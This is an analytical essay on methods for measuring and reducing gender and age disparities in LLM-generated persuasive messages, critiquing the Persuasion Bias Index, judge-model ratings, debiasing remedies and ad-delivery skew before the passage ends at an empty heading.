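The word-embedding association test, which Caliskan and colleagues introduced in 2017, measures what the words typical of each group are associated with. An embedding represents a word as a list of numbers, and words used in similar contexts get similar numbers. In its simplest form, the test calculates

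s(word) = average similarity to career words − average similarity to family words

score = average s of the men's words − average s of the women's words.

A positive score means the men's words are closer to careers and the women's words closer to family. Islam ran the test on the ten nouns and ten adjectives most typical of each gender, and repeated it with words for power and support. All 12 scores were positive, ranging from 0.004 to 0.218, but Islam did not test whether they were larger than chance would produce.

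The test itself produces some of these associations. GPT-4o's typical nouns for women include "home", Llama's include "mother", and Mistral's include "child" and "grandchild". All four are also on the list of family words, so the test compares each word with itself and records a perfect match. "Woman" and "lady" are also typical nouns, and embeddings tend to place such words near family words whatever the message is about. The test also does not weight words by frequency, so a word that appeared a few times counts as much as one that appeared in every message.

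The formality and emotion scores come from classifiers. The formality classifier was trained on Yahoo Answers posts. Its scores may reflect forms of address, because a message that opens with "dude" or "bro" is less formal than one that opens with "ladies". The emotion classifier, GoEmotions, identifies the emotion a text expresses, which is not necessarily the one a reader feels. Islam defines the emotion scores so that they add up to 1 for each message, which means a rise in "caring" has to lower at least one other score.

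None of these measures was designed to detect pressure. How formal or cheerful a message is doesn't determine whether it contains a threat or leaves the reader free to choose.

### PBI's formula

Islam designed the Persuasion Bias Index to fill this gap. It has three parts:

PBI = A + M + I

A (agency) = (high-agency verbs − low-agency verbs) / (high-agency verbs + low-agency verbs)

M (certainty) = (certainty words − hedges) / (certainty words + hedges)

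I (commands) = 0.1 × number of commands

The agency verbs come from a list that Sap and colleagues published in 2017 to study how films portray their characters. Certainty words include "will", "must" and "definitely", and hedges include "might", "could" and "can". A program that analyses grammar finds the commands.

One of Mistral's messages to older women tells the reader to save money, make a difference and ask about solar power. It ends with "Your grandkids and wallet will thank you."

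| Part | What the message contains | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Agency | High-agency verbs only | 1.0 |
| Certainty | "Will", and no hedges | 1.0 |
| Commands | "Save", "Make" and "Ask" | 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 |
| PBI | | 2.3 |

If the last sentence said "could thank you" instead, certainty would fall from 1 to −1 and the PBI from 2.3 to 0.3. This drop from changing one word is nearly nine times GPT-4o's average gap between women and men (0.23), and offsetting it would take 20 extra commands. Short messages contain few such words, so their scores tend to jump between extremes.

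The agency score seems to count some nouns because they are spelled like verbs. Among the scored words in this message, Islam highlights "changes" in "You've seen changes", and the highlighted words in other examples include "waves", "fishing trips" and "storms". In a message that warns of worsening storms, the word "storms" alone appears to have produced the full point for agency. Real verbs can mislead too, because the score counts them whatever their subject, so "Clean energy protects your health" scores as agentic although the reader does nothing.

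The measures miss some kinds of pressure. For example, the message "No solar panels yet? What about your grandchildren?" would score zero because it has no verbs, certainty words or hedges. A friendly invitation to call, write or visit would score higher, at 0.3, because it contains three commands.

### Where the gender gap comes from

The calculations in this part are this reference's own, based on Islam's published averages.

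Many messages contain no verb from the agency list, so the agency formula would divide by zero. Islam reports agency scores for 298 of GPT-4o's 440 messages, 241 of Mistral's and 70 of Llama's, so one of the PBI's three parts is missing for 84% of Llama's messages. The published PBI averages for women and men match the averages of the three parts only if every message without an agency score counts as zero.

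This makes some of the published comparisons much weaker than they look. Llama's average agency score was 0.86 for people aged 45 to 64 and 0.31 for people over 65 (p = 0.01). Each age group received 110 messages, but judging from the averages, only 21 messages to the younger group and 26 to the older group had a score.

When blanks are counted as zero, each model's gender gap splits into three parts. Positive figures mean that messages to men scored higher. The small mismatch for Mistral is due to rounding.

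| Model | Agency | Certainty | Commands | PBI gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.120 | 0.123 | −0.015 | 0.228 |
| Llama-3.3 | −0.009 | 0.141 | −0.007 | 0.125 |
| Mistral-Large-2.1 | −0.039 | 0.123 | −0.020 | 0.063 |

Certainty accounts for about half of the gap for GPT-4o and more than the entire gap for each of the other two models. In Islam's follow-up study, it accounts for 0.129 of the total gap of 0.138 across the three models combined, so calling this a gap in "persuasion" makes it sound broader than it is.

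Adding up the parts of the PBI can also hide a difference. Mistral's certainty gap is as large as GPT-4o's, but its agency and command scores differ in the opposite direction and cancel half of it. A tester who looked only at the PBI would conclude that Mistral treats women and men much the same (p = 0.41) and would miss a clear difference in certainty (p = 0.004).

The scores also depend on the weight of 0.1 given to each command. Islam chose 0.1 to keep commands from dominating the index, but no evidence shows that one command exerts a tenth as much pressure as a switch from neutral to certain wording. If each command counted for more than about 0.42, Mistral's messages to women would score as more forceful than its messages to men. Reversing the gap would take a weight above 1.6 for GPT-4o and above 1.9 for Llama. Reporting the three parts separately avoids choosing a weight.

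### "Together, we can"

Most of the gap is in certainty, so it depends heavily on what counts as a hedge. One of Mistral's messages to women aged 25 to 44 contains the line "Together, we can power our homes and careers with sunshine and wind." The PBI counts "can" as a hedge, so the message gets the lowest possible certainty score, −1, and a PBI of −1.8. But "together, we can" is a rallying cry that presents the goal as achievable and expresses no doubt about whether clean energy works.

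Islam's published examples include ten messages with a certainty score of −1, and "can" is the only visible hedge in each excerpt. All five messages written for women use it in the phrase "we can". Of the five for men, two also use "we can", and three make statements such as "clean energy can boost your health", where "can" is at least a mild qualification.

Ten examples chosen for their extreme scores can't show how common the problem is in 1,320 messages. But they suggest that the certainty gap may exist because the models wrote more "together, we can" slogans for women, which would be a difference in communal language rather than confidence. The certainty gap has the strongest statistical support of the audit's gender results for the PBI and its parts, but it is unclear what the gap means.

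The distinction matters for fairness because hedging more with women gives the two groups different accounts of the same facts, while telling women "we can do this" does not. Recounting the hedges without "can" would show which the audit found, but Islam's published results do not include such a count.

### Labels and topic words in the word lists

A word list can also count a label for the audience as a description of it. In Islam's lists, "lady", "woman" and "girl" count as feminine words, and "guy", "man" and "dude" as masculine ones. "Young" counts as a sign of energy and "senior" as a sign of frailty, so a message that opens with "Seniors!" is scored as portraying the reader as frail, even though it only repeats the label from the prompt. "Young" was the most typical adjective in all three models' context-rich messages to 18-to-24-year-olds, so a finding that models associate young people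 with energy would be partly circular.

Words about the topic cause similar errors. One of Llama's messages for fossil fuels, addressed to men over 65, contains the following words from the age lists:

| Words in the message | Category |
|---|---|
| "Seniors" | Frailty |
| "Support" (oil, gas and coal), "securing" | Warmth |
| "Reliable" (power) | Competence |
| "Power" | Energy |
| "Independence" (from foreign energy) | Independence |
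| "Retirement" | Dependence |

These lists count one short advertisement for coal as portraying its reader as frail, energetic, dependent and independent. Topic words distort comparisons less when every group gets the same topics, because they tend to cancel out. They still add noise, and they create a false gap if a model uses them more for one group. Labels distort comparisons more because they differ between the groups by design.

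The PBI doesn't use these lists, so labels such as "senior" do not affect it directly.

### The impossible age table

Islam's odds ratios for age compare each group with the other three combined. If one group has a larger share of warmth words than the rest, its share is above the overall average. All four groups can't be above average, so at least one ratio should be 1 or lower. In the published table, all of them are above 1 for all three models:

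| Model | 18–24 | 25–44 | 45–64 | 65+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.5 | 4.5 | 12.1 | 6.3 |
| Llama-3.3 | 2.8 | 4.4 | 10.5 | 6.3 |
| Mistral-Large-2.1 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 7.0 | 3.4 |

The formula adds 1 to every count to avoid dividing by zero, which can push all four ratios above 1 when a category is very rare. If no message contained any words from a category, each ratio would be about 3, because the added 1 is a larger share of one group's text than of the other three groups' combined. But this effect can't produce figures such as 4.5, 12.1 and 6.3 in one row.

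The rows for coldness, incompetence and risk are impossible in the opposite direction, with ratios below 0.06 for every age group in every model. The over-65s have the lowest frailty ratio in all three models, even though "senior" counts as a frailty word and the published Llama and Mistral messages to older men both use it. These errors suggest a fault in how the program calculated the comparison group.

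The claim that models write more warmly to older people has better support in Islam's follow-up, which scored warmth in the 1,320 context-rich messages. Warmth rose with each step up in age, and the difference between the oldest and youngest groups was 0.155 (95% interval 0.117 to 0.194). The warmth score is also a word count, so it could have some of the same problems with labels and topic words, but the follow-up compares matched messages and its scores include no impossible values.

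### What supports the PBI

Islam offers two kinds of evidence for the PBI. The first is that it measures something other than positive or negative tone. Its correlation with VADER, a standard sentiment score, was −0.05 for GPT-4o, 0.11 for Llama and 0.02 for Mistral. An index that merely rewarded cheerful messages would have correlated strongly with sentiment, so these results rule out that mistake. But random numbers would also be nearly uncorrelated with VADER. To show that the PBI measures pressure, Islam would need to show that it agrees with another measure of pressure.

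Islam also published examples from the highest and lowest tenth of scores in each group, with the scored words highlighted. This is a strength because readers can see why a message got its score and notice problems like those with "can" and "storms". It is less clear whether the examples support the index. The message with a PBI of −1.8 tells women to "Join the future!" and lead the nation, and many readers would probably find it as pushy as some of the high-scoring ones.

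More support comes from outside the audit. Pauli and colleagues, who used a judge model instead of word lists, found that texts for men were more direct and texts for women more polite. They told the judge to count hedging as part of politeness, so the result fits Islam's certainty gap. They also covered other topics and, apart from Llama 3.3, other models. Two such different methods are unlikely to agree by accident, so the result supports the general pattern in tone. It doesn't show that the PBI can rank two messages correctly or that a gap of 0.2 is twice as serious as a gap of 0.1.

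### Word lists compared with judge models

A word list costs almost nothing to run, and a judge model is cheap enough that cost hardly matters to the choice between them. Pauli and colleagues spent about $1.15 to $1.30 using GPT-4o to compare 150 pairs of messages in both orders. At that rate, judging all 660 of Islam's gender pairs would cost about $6.

Word lists are more transparent than judge models. A tester who doubts a PBI score can count the words, change the list and recompute the score. A judge model can generate a reason for its rating, but that reason may not be what produced the rating. However, a judge model can distinguish "we can do this" from "this can sometimes help", and it can detect flattery, appeals to guilt or threats that contain none of the listed words.

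Both methods give repeatable scores when the set-up stays the same. A word list always gives the same score to the same text. In Islam's follow-up, when the judge model Gemma 4 rated the same pair twice, its ratings were identical in about 98% of cases. Changing the set-up has a much larger effect. Rewording the instructions shifted average ratings by 0.04 to 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 3. Ratings from different prompts or judges should therefore never be pooled or compared directly.

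The follow-up also had a second judge, Olmo 3.1, rate the same pairs. Each judge scored how much the two messages in a pair differed.

| Difference rated | Identical ratings | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty | 25% | 0.23 |
| Directive force | 35% | 0.27 |
| Assertiveness | 37% | 0.27 |
| Warmth | 61% | 0.44 |
| Overall framing | 62% | 0.41 |
| Content | 69% | 0.54 |

The judges agreed least on the three qualities closest to the PBI. Olmo's ratings for certainty were 0.78 points higher on average. These judges rated only the size of each difference, so their scores, unlike word counts, can't show whether women or men got the more forceful message.

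Judges are more reliable on averages than on single pairs. The correlations above 0.8 between Pauli and colleagues' two judges are based on averages over 140 or 150 pairs, in which errors on individual pairs largely cancel out. When the researchers swapped the order of the texts in the gender comparisons, the scores from one judge, GPT-4o, agreed in 75% to 81% of cases.

The most important comparison is with human judgement, but there is little evidence on it. Pauli and colleagues chose GPT-4o because Bavaresco and colleagues had found in 2025 that it matched human judgement better than five other strong models across 20 language tasks, but none of those tasks concerned persuasive pressure. In Islam's follow-up, one person rated 160 pairs, and the correlations with two judge models ranged from 0.21 to 0.35. That person unknowingly rated eight of the pairs twice and gave the same answer only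 54% of the time, which is too inconsistent for any measure to match the ratings closely.

Word lists also have a mixed record. In the bedtime stories that Muthukumarana and colleagues studied, word counts matched human ratings fairly well for communal language but not reliably for agentic language, the kind the PBI depends on. Islam did not compare the PBI with human ratings in either study.

Islam's word-replacement test also gives direct evidence that the PBI and judge models measure different things. Islam used simple word replacements to shrink the average PBI difference within gender pairs from 0.73 to 0.31. But Gemma's average rating of how much the messages differed in style rose from 0.71 to 0.76, and Olmo's ratings rose as well. If both methods measured the same pressure, these ratings should have fallen. The replacements may have made some messages read oddly, which would affect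 a judge's rating but not a word count. Either way, a smaller PBI gap is not enough to show that two groups are getting more similar treatment.

Neither word lists nor judges are clearly better. Word lists suit narrow questions that a tester can define in advance, such as whether "could save" appears more often in messages to women. Judges suit broader questions about tone, provided the tester relies on averages over many pairs.

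### Checks before relying on a measure

The tester masks demographic labels by replacing "ladies", "seniors", "young woman" and similar words with "reader" in both messages, then scores them again. If the gap disappears, the measure was reacting to the label. Masking matters more for some kinds of text than others. In Pauli and colleagues' study, gendered words appeared in only 11% of Llama's personal messages for women, but in 98% of its political arguments aimed at women. Masking hardly changed their judge's results, but it would greatly change scores from a word list that counts "lady" as feminine.

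Leaving the audience out of the judge's instructions is not enough, because the messages themselves can name it. The judges in Islam's follow-up were not told the audience, but many of the messages addressed "Midwest sisters" or "young women". Content that only hints at the audience, such as a mention of grandchildren, should stay in the messages because it is part of what the test compares.

To compare the measure with human ratings, at least two people should read each masked pair and say which message pushes the reader harder. The tester then checks how often the measure picks the same message. With 200 pairs, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points, so 60% agreement would be better than chance, though not by much. The pairs should come from the whole range of scores, because any measure looks better on the most extreme examples.

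A few hand-written pairs of phrases can reveal faults in a measure. Changing "you might consider solar" to "you must switch to solar" should raise the score. Changing "together, we can" to "together, let's" should leave it roughly the same, but on the PBI it removes a hedge and may add a command. The tester should fix such faults before scoring the real messages, because after seeing the results it is easy to choose the word list that gives the preferred answer.

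**Testers should use a second, independent measure.** The PBI and its certainty score don't count as two measures, because the PBI includes the certainty score. A judge model is a better second measure to use with a word list, as long as it did not write the messages and the tester asks it which message is more forceful, not just how different they are. If both measures show more force towards men on masked text, the finding is much more reliable than either result alone. If they disagree, the tester should report both results and have people read the pairs on which the measures differ most.

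## Whether disparities can be reduced while the text stays relevant

Suppose a message tells older women that solar panels "could" cut their heating bills, while the men's version says "will". Changing one word would make the two equally certain, and both would still be about heating bills. This suggests that a model can use the same tone for every group and still tailor the content. But tone often comes with the subject, so making it equal could make messages generic. For example, removing the emotion from Llama's carbon-tax argument for women might also mean removing the reference to single mothers.

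Testing these expectations requires measuring both the disparity between groups and personalisation fidelity (how well a text fits the audience and context named in the request) before and after each remedy. Researchers have tried most remedies on quiz questions, biographies or recommendations. Islam tried two of the remedies on persuasive messages.

### Training a model on matched pairs

Islam's training study, from June 2026, used 440 prompts, 240 on climate and 200 on vaccination. Each named a gender, an age group, a US region and a theme, and asked for a message of 70 to 140 words. The method has five steps:

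1. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model with 7 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), writes one message per prompt.
2. The same model, or a 32-billion-parameter "teacher" from the same family, revises the messages. Most versions revise both messages of a matched pair together, with instructions to make tone, emotion, certainty and commands comparable while keeping each audience.
3. A program rejects revisions that fail any threshold. In the strictest version, the PBI gap must shrink by at least 0.05, fidelity must be at least 0.90, and gaps in formality, emotion and word choice must not grow.
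4. Among the remaining candidates, the program keeps those that no other candidate beats on every measure, and a weighted score picks one of them.
5. The small model trains on the chosen texts, and then on pairs of a better and a worse text, so that it learns to prefer the better one.

In an invented example of step 4, revision A shrinks the PBI gap by 0.30 and has a fidelity of 0.93. B shrinks the gap by 0.20 with a fidelity of 0.96, and C shrinks it by 0.15 with a fidelity of 0.94. B beats C on both measures, so C drops out. With the weights used in the main runs (1.2 for the PBI gap, 1.0 for fidelity and 0 for everything else), A scores 1.2 × 0.30 + 0.93 = 1.29 and B scores 1.20, so A becomes the training text. C can still serve as the worse text in step 5.

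Islam compared nine versions of the method. Three use the small model's own revisions and six use the teacher's. Only two of those six include the final preference training.

### Results that reverse between domains

The table shows the average PBI gap within gender pairs, followed by fidelity, for the original model and four of the nine versions.

| Version | Climate: gap / fidelity | Vaccination: gap / fidelity |
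|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.833 / 0.954 | 0.844 / 0.959 |
| Own revisions in pairs, PBI threshold only | 0.791 / 0.949 | 0.764 / 0.963 |
| Teacher, one message at a time | 0.747 / 0.925 | 0.822 / 0.913 |
| Teacher, pairs, strictest thresholds | 0.877 / 0.958 | 0.747 / 0.962 |
| Teacher, with preference training | 0.759 / 0.947 | 0.927 / 0.950 |

The strictest teacher version had the smallest gap in vaccination but a wider gap than the original model in climate. The version with preference training did the reverse. Five of the nine versions narrowed the gap in one domain and widened it in the other.

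Chance is a simpler explanation for these results than Islam's conclusion that the best method depends on the domain. The gaps are averages over only 120 climate pairs and 100 vaccination pairs, with one message per prompt and one reported run of each version. If the differences within pairs follow a bell curve, the change from one model to another has a standard error of roughly 0.08 for climate and 0.09 for vaccination. None of the 18 changes is larger than about 1.2 standard errors. The nine versions also differ from one another by no more than chance would produce. Without a same-cue baseline, we don't know how much of the original gap a remedy could have removed.

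The results for formality are firmer. In the original climate messages, the reader's age group explained about 53% of the variation in formality, judging from the published statistics. After training, it explained between 28% and 44%, depending on the version. The share also fell for all nine versions of the vaccination messages, though for one it fell by almost nothing. In the climate messages, the number of emotions that differed significantly between women and men fell from 11 to between 1 and 6. The original vaccination messages had only one such difference, about what chance would produce among 28 emotions. Emotional differences between age groups mostly remained.

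Islam then repeated seven of the versions with a different small model, Google's Gemma-2-9B. For climate, all seven narrowed the gender gap in PBI, the best of them from 0.98 to 0.77. For vaccination, six of the seven widened it, in one case from 0.88 to 1.10. Within each domain, all seven are compared with the same original messages, so an unusually large or small gap in those messages would make every version look better or worse than it is.

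Some of the training sets were also very small. One Gemma version trained on 14 preference pairs for vaccination messages, enough for about two model updates at eight pairs each. Training and testing used the same grid of prompts, so the results don't show how the models would handle a new theme.

### Does fairness cost relevance?

Islam describes the results as a trade-off between fairness and personalisation. The teacher version that revised one message at a time fits this description best. In climate, it had the smallest gender gap and the lowest fidelity, but in vaccination it lost even more fidelity and barely narrowed the gap.

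Across all nine versions, there is only weak evidence of a trade-off between equal treatment and relevance. If there were one, the versions with the smallest gender gaps should have the lowest fidelity. The correlation between gap and fidelity is 0.37 in climate, which is the expected direction, but −0.29 in vaccination, which is the opposite. With nine versions, neither correlation is distinguishable from zero. Fidelity fell in 14 of the 18 cases, but by only 0.008 on average, so training may slightly reduce fidelity largely regardless of how much it narrows the gap.

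Some versions reduced disparities while keeping the text relevant. For vaccination, training on the small model's own paired revisions raised fidelity slightly and did better than the original model on eight of the ten published measures. This version had no fidelity threshold, so the filter did not guarantee the gain in fidelity. On Gemma, the version with the smallest gender gap for climate kept its fidelity at 0.985.

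These figures don't prove that the texts stayed tailored, though. Fidelity stayed between 0.91 and 0.96 out of 1 in the main runs, and a measure that varies so little may be missing real changes. Islam scored it with a classifier that judges whether a text supports a statement. The prompts state the reader's gender but explicitly require relevance only to the domain, stance, theme and region. One original vaccination message for young men mentions young adults and the Northeast but contains nothing specific to men. A training method could remove every trace of gender from such messages without making them fit the request any worse.

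A tester could check the relevance measure by scoring each message written for women as if it had been requested for men. If the score hardly drops, the measure can't detect a loss of tailoring to gender, so a high average score after training is no evidence that the messages are still tailored. Testers could also ask readers which of two messages is more relevant to them.

### Removing the attribute

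A campaign could avoid all this training by deleting "Female" and "Male" from its prompts. The two prompts would then be identical, and the messages would differ only by chance. Clean energy messages would lose little of value, since gender doesn't affect whether someone's roof suits solar panels. But deleting age from a prompt about shingles vaccines would be a mistake, because the advice depends on age.

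In *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) automated this distinction. Their system finds phrases such as "I am a senior citizen" and uses a model to classify whether the answer requires them. Another model rewrites the question without the irrelevant phrases, and the chatbot answers the rewritten question. An optional last step adapts the answer's style to the user, but the system returns the neutral answer if this changes the meaning.

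The researchers tested three models with 18 stated identities and measured how much performance varied between identities. The variation fell by 77% on factual questions, 89% on general knowledge, 73% on ambiguous questions and 57% on harmful requests that the model should refuse. On the factual questions, Llama 3.3 was about as accurate as it was with no stated identity (80.5% against 80.3%).

People checked 500 rewritten questions and agreed with 98.8% of the rewrites. But most of the identities had been added to questions where they made no difference, so a system that deleted every identity would probably have scored well too. The tests of difference awareness showed that deciding what is relevant is much harder when group differences matter.

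The optional last step bears somewhat on whether tone and content can be separated. The system gave people with a high-school education and people with a PhD answers at different reading levels while keeping accuracy nearly equal. A plain instruction to adapt the style made performance more unequal on two of the three benchmarks. The study did not test the reverse, varying the content while holding the tone constant, which is usually the aim in persuasion.

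Deleting a label also leaves other cues in the text. In *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (Yan, Wu and Le, 2026), five models recommended films after conversations that only hinted at the user's race, gender or age, for example by mentioning Kwanzaa. Hints that the user was Black or a child shifted the recommendations of all five models, while hints that the user was White shifted none.

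The researchers also removed the cue inside three of the models by finding the pattern of internal activity it produced and subtracting that pattern while the model wrote. In one test, this cut the share of gender-stereotyped films in Mistral-7B's recommendations by 17 percentage points and left the share of race-stereotyped films almost unchanged. Stereotyped content fell significantly in only 7 of 18 settings, and the other attribute was unaffected in only 3 of those 7. Yan and colleagues warn that the technique could also remove useful adaptation, such as suitable films for a child. The technique needs access to a model's internals, which a campaign using a commercial chatbot does not have.

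Soundararajan and Delany (2025) rewrote existing biographies to obscure the subjects' gender, then used them to train a program that predicts occupations. Rewriting with their system reduced the program's gender bias by 89% for nurses and 62% for surgeons and kept its accuracy. Rewriting with a language model alone reduced it by 44% and 12%. This suggests that merely asking a model to hide gender leaves many clues behind, though hiding gender in a biography is a different task from writing a relevant message.

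### Instructions to be fair

Adding a fairness instruction to the prompt is the easiest remedy, but its results are the least predictable. *RupeeBias* (2026), an audit of economic guidance for people in India, added "Please ensure your response is fair and unbiased", which usually reduced bias but increased it for some models. In *When LLMs Imagine People* (2026), an instruction to avoid stereotypes did not significantly improve any measure of bias in invented characters.

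More specific instructions can fail too. *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) told two models not to penalise grammar, spelling or informal language when grading students' work. Both still penalised writing style, with medium to very large effects. Yan and colleagues found that telling models to ignore demographics had much less effect than removing the internal signal, and in some tests of Mistral the instruction made the recommendations more stereotyped.

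A prompt that reduces disparities in one model can increase them in another. *Analysis Of Linguistic Stereotypes in Single and Multi-Agent Generative AI Architectures* (2026) compared responses to African American English and standard English, scoring bias from 1 to 10. Assigning the model a role reduced the gap between dialects from 2.03 to 0.67 for Claude Haiku but did not reduce it for Llama 3.2. Asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced the gap for Claude and Phi-4 Mini but raised it from 1.19 to 1.95 for Llama.

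Results also depend on the task. In the study by Zhang, Chen and colleagues, an instruction not to use the user's identity reduced variation by 73% on general knowledge and by about 10% on factual and ambiguous questions, but increased it by 32% on harmful requests. A developer who tested only general knowledge would have thought the instruction worked well.

None of these studies told a model to keep its persuasive tone constant across audiences. An instruction like "use the same tone for everyone" would be hard to follow for a model that writes one message at a time, because it doesn't have the other group's message to match. A fixed standard, such as "use 'will' only for proven effects and include exactly two commands", would be easier to follow and to check, but it is untested.

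### Rewriting only the biased parts

An editor can instead change only some sentences in a finished text. In *White Men Lead, Black Women Help?*, Wan and Chang (2024) trained a classifier to find communal sentences in biographies, professor reviews and reference letters. A language model then rewrote only those sentences to sound more agentic. Wan and Chang compared this method with adding a fairness instruction to the prompt, for three models and all three kinds of text. They measured bias by how much the balance of agentic and communal sentences varied between groups.

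Overall bias was lowest with selective rewriting in five of the nine cases, with the instruction in two, and with the untouched text in two. Rewriting was better on average, but it increased bias in three cases, compared with four for the instruction, so it is not safe to use without checking.

Rewriting can widen a disparity. In Mistral's professor reviews, it raised the share of agentic sentences for every group, including from 48% to 65% for White men and from 38% to 51% for Black women. The gap between these two groups grew from 10 to 13 percentage points. An editor that only changes text in one direction has no check for whether two groups are level. In persuasive messages, it would also increase the pressure on everyone, and replacing every "could" with "will" would make some claims false.

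Islam's follow-up avoids this by editing matched pairs towards the midpoint of their PBI scores. A model proposed a revision of each message. To be accepted, the revision had to keep at least 60% of the wording, and a judge model had to find the pair more alike in tone. A different judge, Gemma 4, then rated the results, because the revisions had been selected to satisfy the first judge.

The improvements were real but very small. Gemma had rated the overall difference within gender pairs at about 1.25 on a scale from 0 to 3. Always editing the message with the lower PBI reduced this by 0.017, editing whichever message was better to edit reduced it by 0.032, and editing both reduced it by 0.035. Most pairs did not change, which lowers these average reductions. The rule that edited both messages changed only 18% of pairs, and the difference within those pairs fell by about 0.19.

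As with Islam's word replacements, two kinds of model rewriting aimed only at the PBI shrank the PBI gap between genders and between age groups, but both independent judges then rated the messages as more different in tone than before. This is also a problem for the June study, which trained models to shrink PBI gaps and then counted smaller gaps as success.

Preserving the content was harder than preserving the wording. Islam used a second program to check for changes of meaning that the 60% rule had missed. The program flagged at least one edit in 24% of all gender pairs when the system could choose which message to edit, and in 16% when the system edited both. A flagged edit may not have changed the meaning, but some changes were serious. One accepted revision changed both the age group the message addressed and what it recommended.

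## What to do before and after release

No remedy reliably narrows every gap, so an organisation that wants to send tailored messages has to decide which differences it will accept. Lawmakers and companies can either bar demographic conditioning for some kinds of persuasion, such as election messages, or allow it only if the messages pass a test.

### Ban the label or test the text

Supporters of a ban on demographic labels in political prompts can point out that the labels add little. In the large UK trials by Hackenburg and colleagues, personalisation added less than half a percentage point to persuasion on average. The risk is hard to measure, because word lists and judge models can disagree and a gap in one model may reverse in the next. An inspector can check for a label such as "Female, 65+" by reading the prompt, without measuring the risk.

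A ban also protects recipients, who can't compare the versions. Telling them about the targeting may not help much. In March 2026, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, held an event on political advertising. One speaker cited internal research suggesting that transparency does not undo the effects of microtargeting, according to the board's *Report on stakeholder event on processing of personal data* (2026).

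Supporters of testing reply that banning a label doesn't stop tailoring. A campaign can ask for a message to "grandmothers" or to people with certain hobbies and get much the same text. A ban could also block useful messages, such as vaccine advice that depends on age.

Strict rules can reduce communication overall. Participants at the EDPB event said that many platforms and publishers had cut back or stopped political advertising in the EU to avoid the new rules. They said this left some markets with very little online political advertising, even during elections. The event summary gives no figures, and the participants included companies that sell advertising. But Google and Meta both withdrew from political advertising in the EU in autumn 2025.

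A ban on using demographic labels to tailor text makes the most sense when the attribute has no bearing on the facts and the sender's interests may differ from the reader's, as when an election message varies with gender. The case for a ban is weakest for health advice. A reasonable compromise is to bar the labels by default in political persuasion and require a stated reason for using them elsewhere.

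### Does the message need the attribute?

Campaign staff can start by asking what would be wrong or missing in the text if the model weren't given the attribute. A message about solar panels would lose nothing if the model weren't given the reader's gender. Age may matter in a message about a heating grant if only pensioners can apply.

If the campaign keeps the attribute, it should write down the reason before generating any text. It should also keep the data it uses to send messages separate from the data it gives the model. A mailing list may contain titles, birth dates and past donations, but none of them has to go into the prompt.

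### Testing the product people will use

A product can treat groups differently even if its model treated them alike in a laboratory test, because each part of the product can add or remove differences in treatment.

| Part of the product | How a gap could arise | Check |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | It asks for a "protective" tone with vulnerable readers, and the model applies this to older women | Run the matched pairs with the real system prompt |
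| Memory or customer records | They add further cues, such as a title | Change one attribute and keep the rest |
| Safety filter | It blocks more messages for one group | Compare the rates of blocked messages |
| Human editors | They soften the women's versions | Score the messages as sent |
| Delivery system | It shows the message mostly to men | Compare the people reached with the people intended |

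Testing is quickest when it begins with the last stage and scores the text people would receive. If there is a gap between groups, the tester can remove one part at a time to find its source. If a campaign will send only a dozen fixed messages, people can read all of them. Sampling and statistics are for products that write a new text for each recipient.

### When the delivery system chooses the audience

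An advertiser on a social network chooses which people are eligible to see an ad, and the platform selects who sees it from that group. The platform usually runs an auction for each view, in which an ad's value depends partly on the advertiser's bid and partly on the estimated chance that the person will respond.

Suppose an advertiser bids $1 per click, and the platform predicts that 2% of men and 1% of women will click. Showing the ad is then worth 2 cents per view for men and 1 cent for women. If competing ads are worth 1.5 cents per view, the advertiser wins every auction for men and none for women, despite writing one text and aiming it at everybody. Real bids vary, so the audience is usually skewed toward men rather than entirely male.

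Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019) demonstrated this on Facebook in *Discrimination through Optimization*. They bought job ads with the same target audience and budget, but the ads for lumber jobs reached an audience that was 90% male and 72% White, while those for supermarket cashiers reached one that was 85% female. To test whether users' reactions explained such skews, they also ran ads with images so transparent that only software could detect them. Facebook still delivered these ads according to the gender stereotype of the hidden image, so its own predictions must have caused at least part of the skew.

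The same ad reached an audience that was more than 55% male at the lowest budgets and less than 45% male at the highest, probably because women cost more to reach.

Later studies found similar skews elsewhere. In *Ad Delivery Algorithms* (2021), Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues found that Facebook showed political ads mainly to people likely to agree with them and charged more to reach everyone else. In *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (2021), Imana, Korolova and Heidemann compared ads for jobs that required similar qualifications. They found a gender skew on Facebook but not on LinkedIn, which suggests the skew is avoidable.

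After settling a US government case about housing ads in 2022, Meta built a system that makes the audience an ad reaches more closely match the audience eligible to see it. Meta later extended the system to job and credit ads. Clean-energy campaigns are in none of these categories. European Union lawmakers also note, in the preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2024/900 on the transparency and targeting of political advertising* (2024), that delivery algorithms can have effects the sponsor did not intend.

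Automatic delivery can bring back tailoring that a campaign has removed. Meta's and Google's advertising tools can generate several versions of an ad's text and select which one to show. For example, half the versions might be forceful, with a score of 0.8, and half gentle, with a score of 0.2, with none written for a particular gender. If the platform shows a forceful version in 70% of men's views and 40% of women's, the average score is 0.62 for men and 0.44 for women.

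A campaign can prevent this by showing the versions in fixed rotation. If it lets the platform choose, it should ask for the number of views by version, gender and age, and calculate the average score per view for each group.

### Setting thresholds before seeing results

With enough measures, almost any product can look fair on some of them. In Islam's training study, the strictest teacher version for climate messages improved five of the ten published measures and worsened the other five. A developer who chose the measures after seeing these results could have presented that version as a success or a failure.

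Islam recommends selecting models by "bounded regression", which means a change must improve its target without making any other measure worse by more than a set amount. The same idea works for a release. The tester sets a limit for every measure, including those nobody expects to fail. Some limits should apply to the gap between groups and others to each message.

It isn't enough for the gap to be statistically insignificant, since a very small test would nearly always meet that standard. A better rule is that the whole 95% confidence interval for the gap must lie within the limit. For a limit of δ and a standard deviation of σ, a product with no real gap has an 80% chance of passing if the number of messages per group is

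n = 2σ² × (1.96 + 1.28)² / δ².

With σ = 0.4, roughly the figure for certainty in Islam's audit, and a limit of 0.10, this gives about 336 messages per group. Under this rule, generating too few messages makes it harder for the product to pass, so testers have a good reason to generate enough.

Requiring a product to pass every check makes it less likely that an unfair product is released, but more likely that a fair one is rejected. If a perfectly fair product has a 90% chance of passing each of five independent checks, it passes all five only 59% of the time. The remedy is to generate more messages at the start rather than relax a limit after a check fails.

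### A release decision for the clean-energy message

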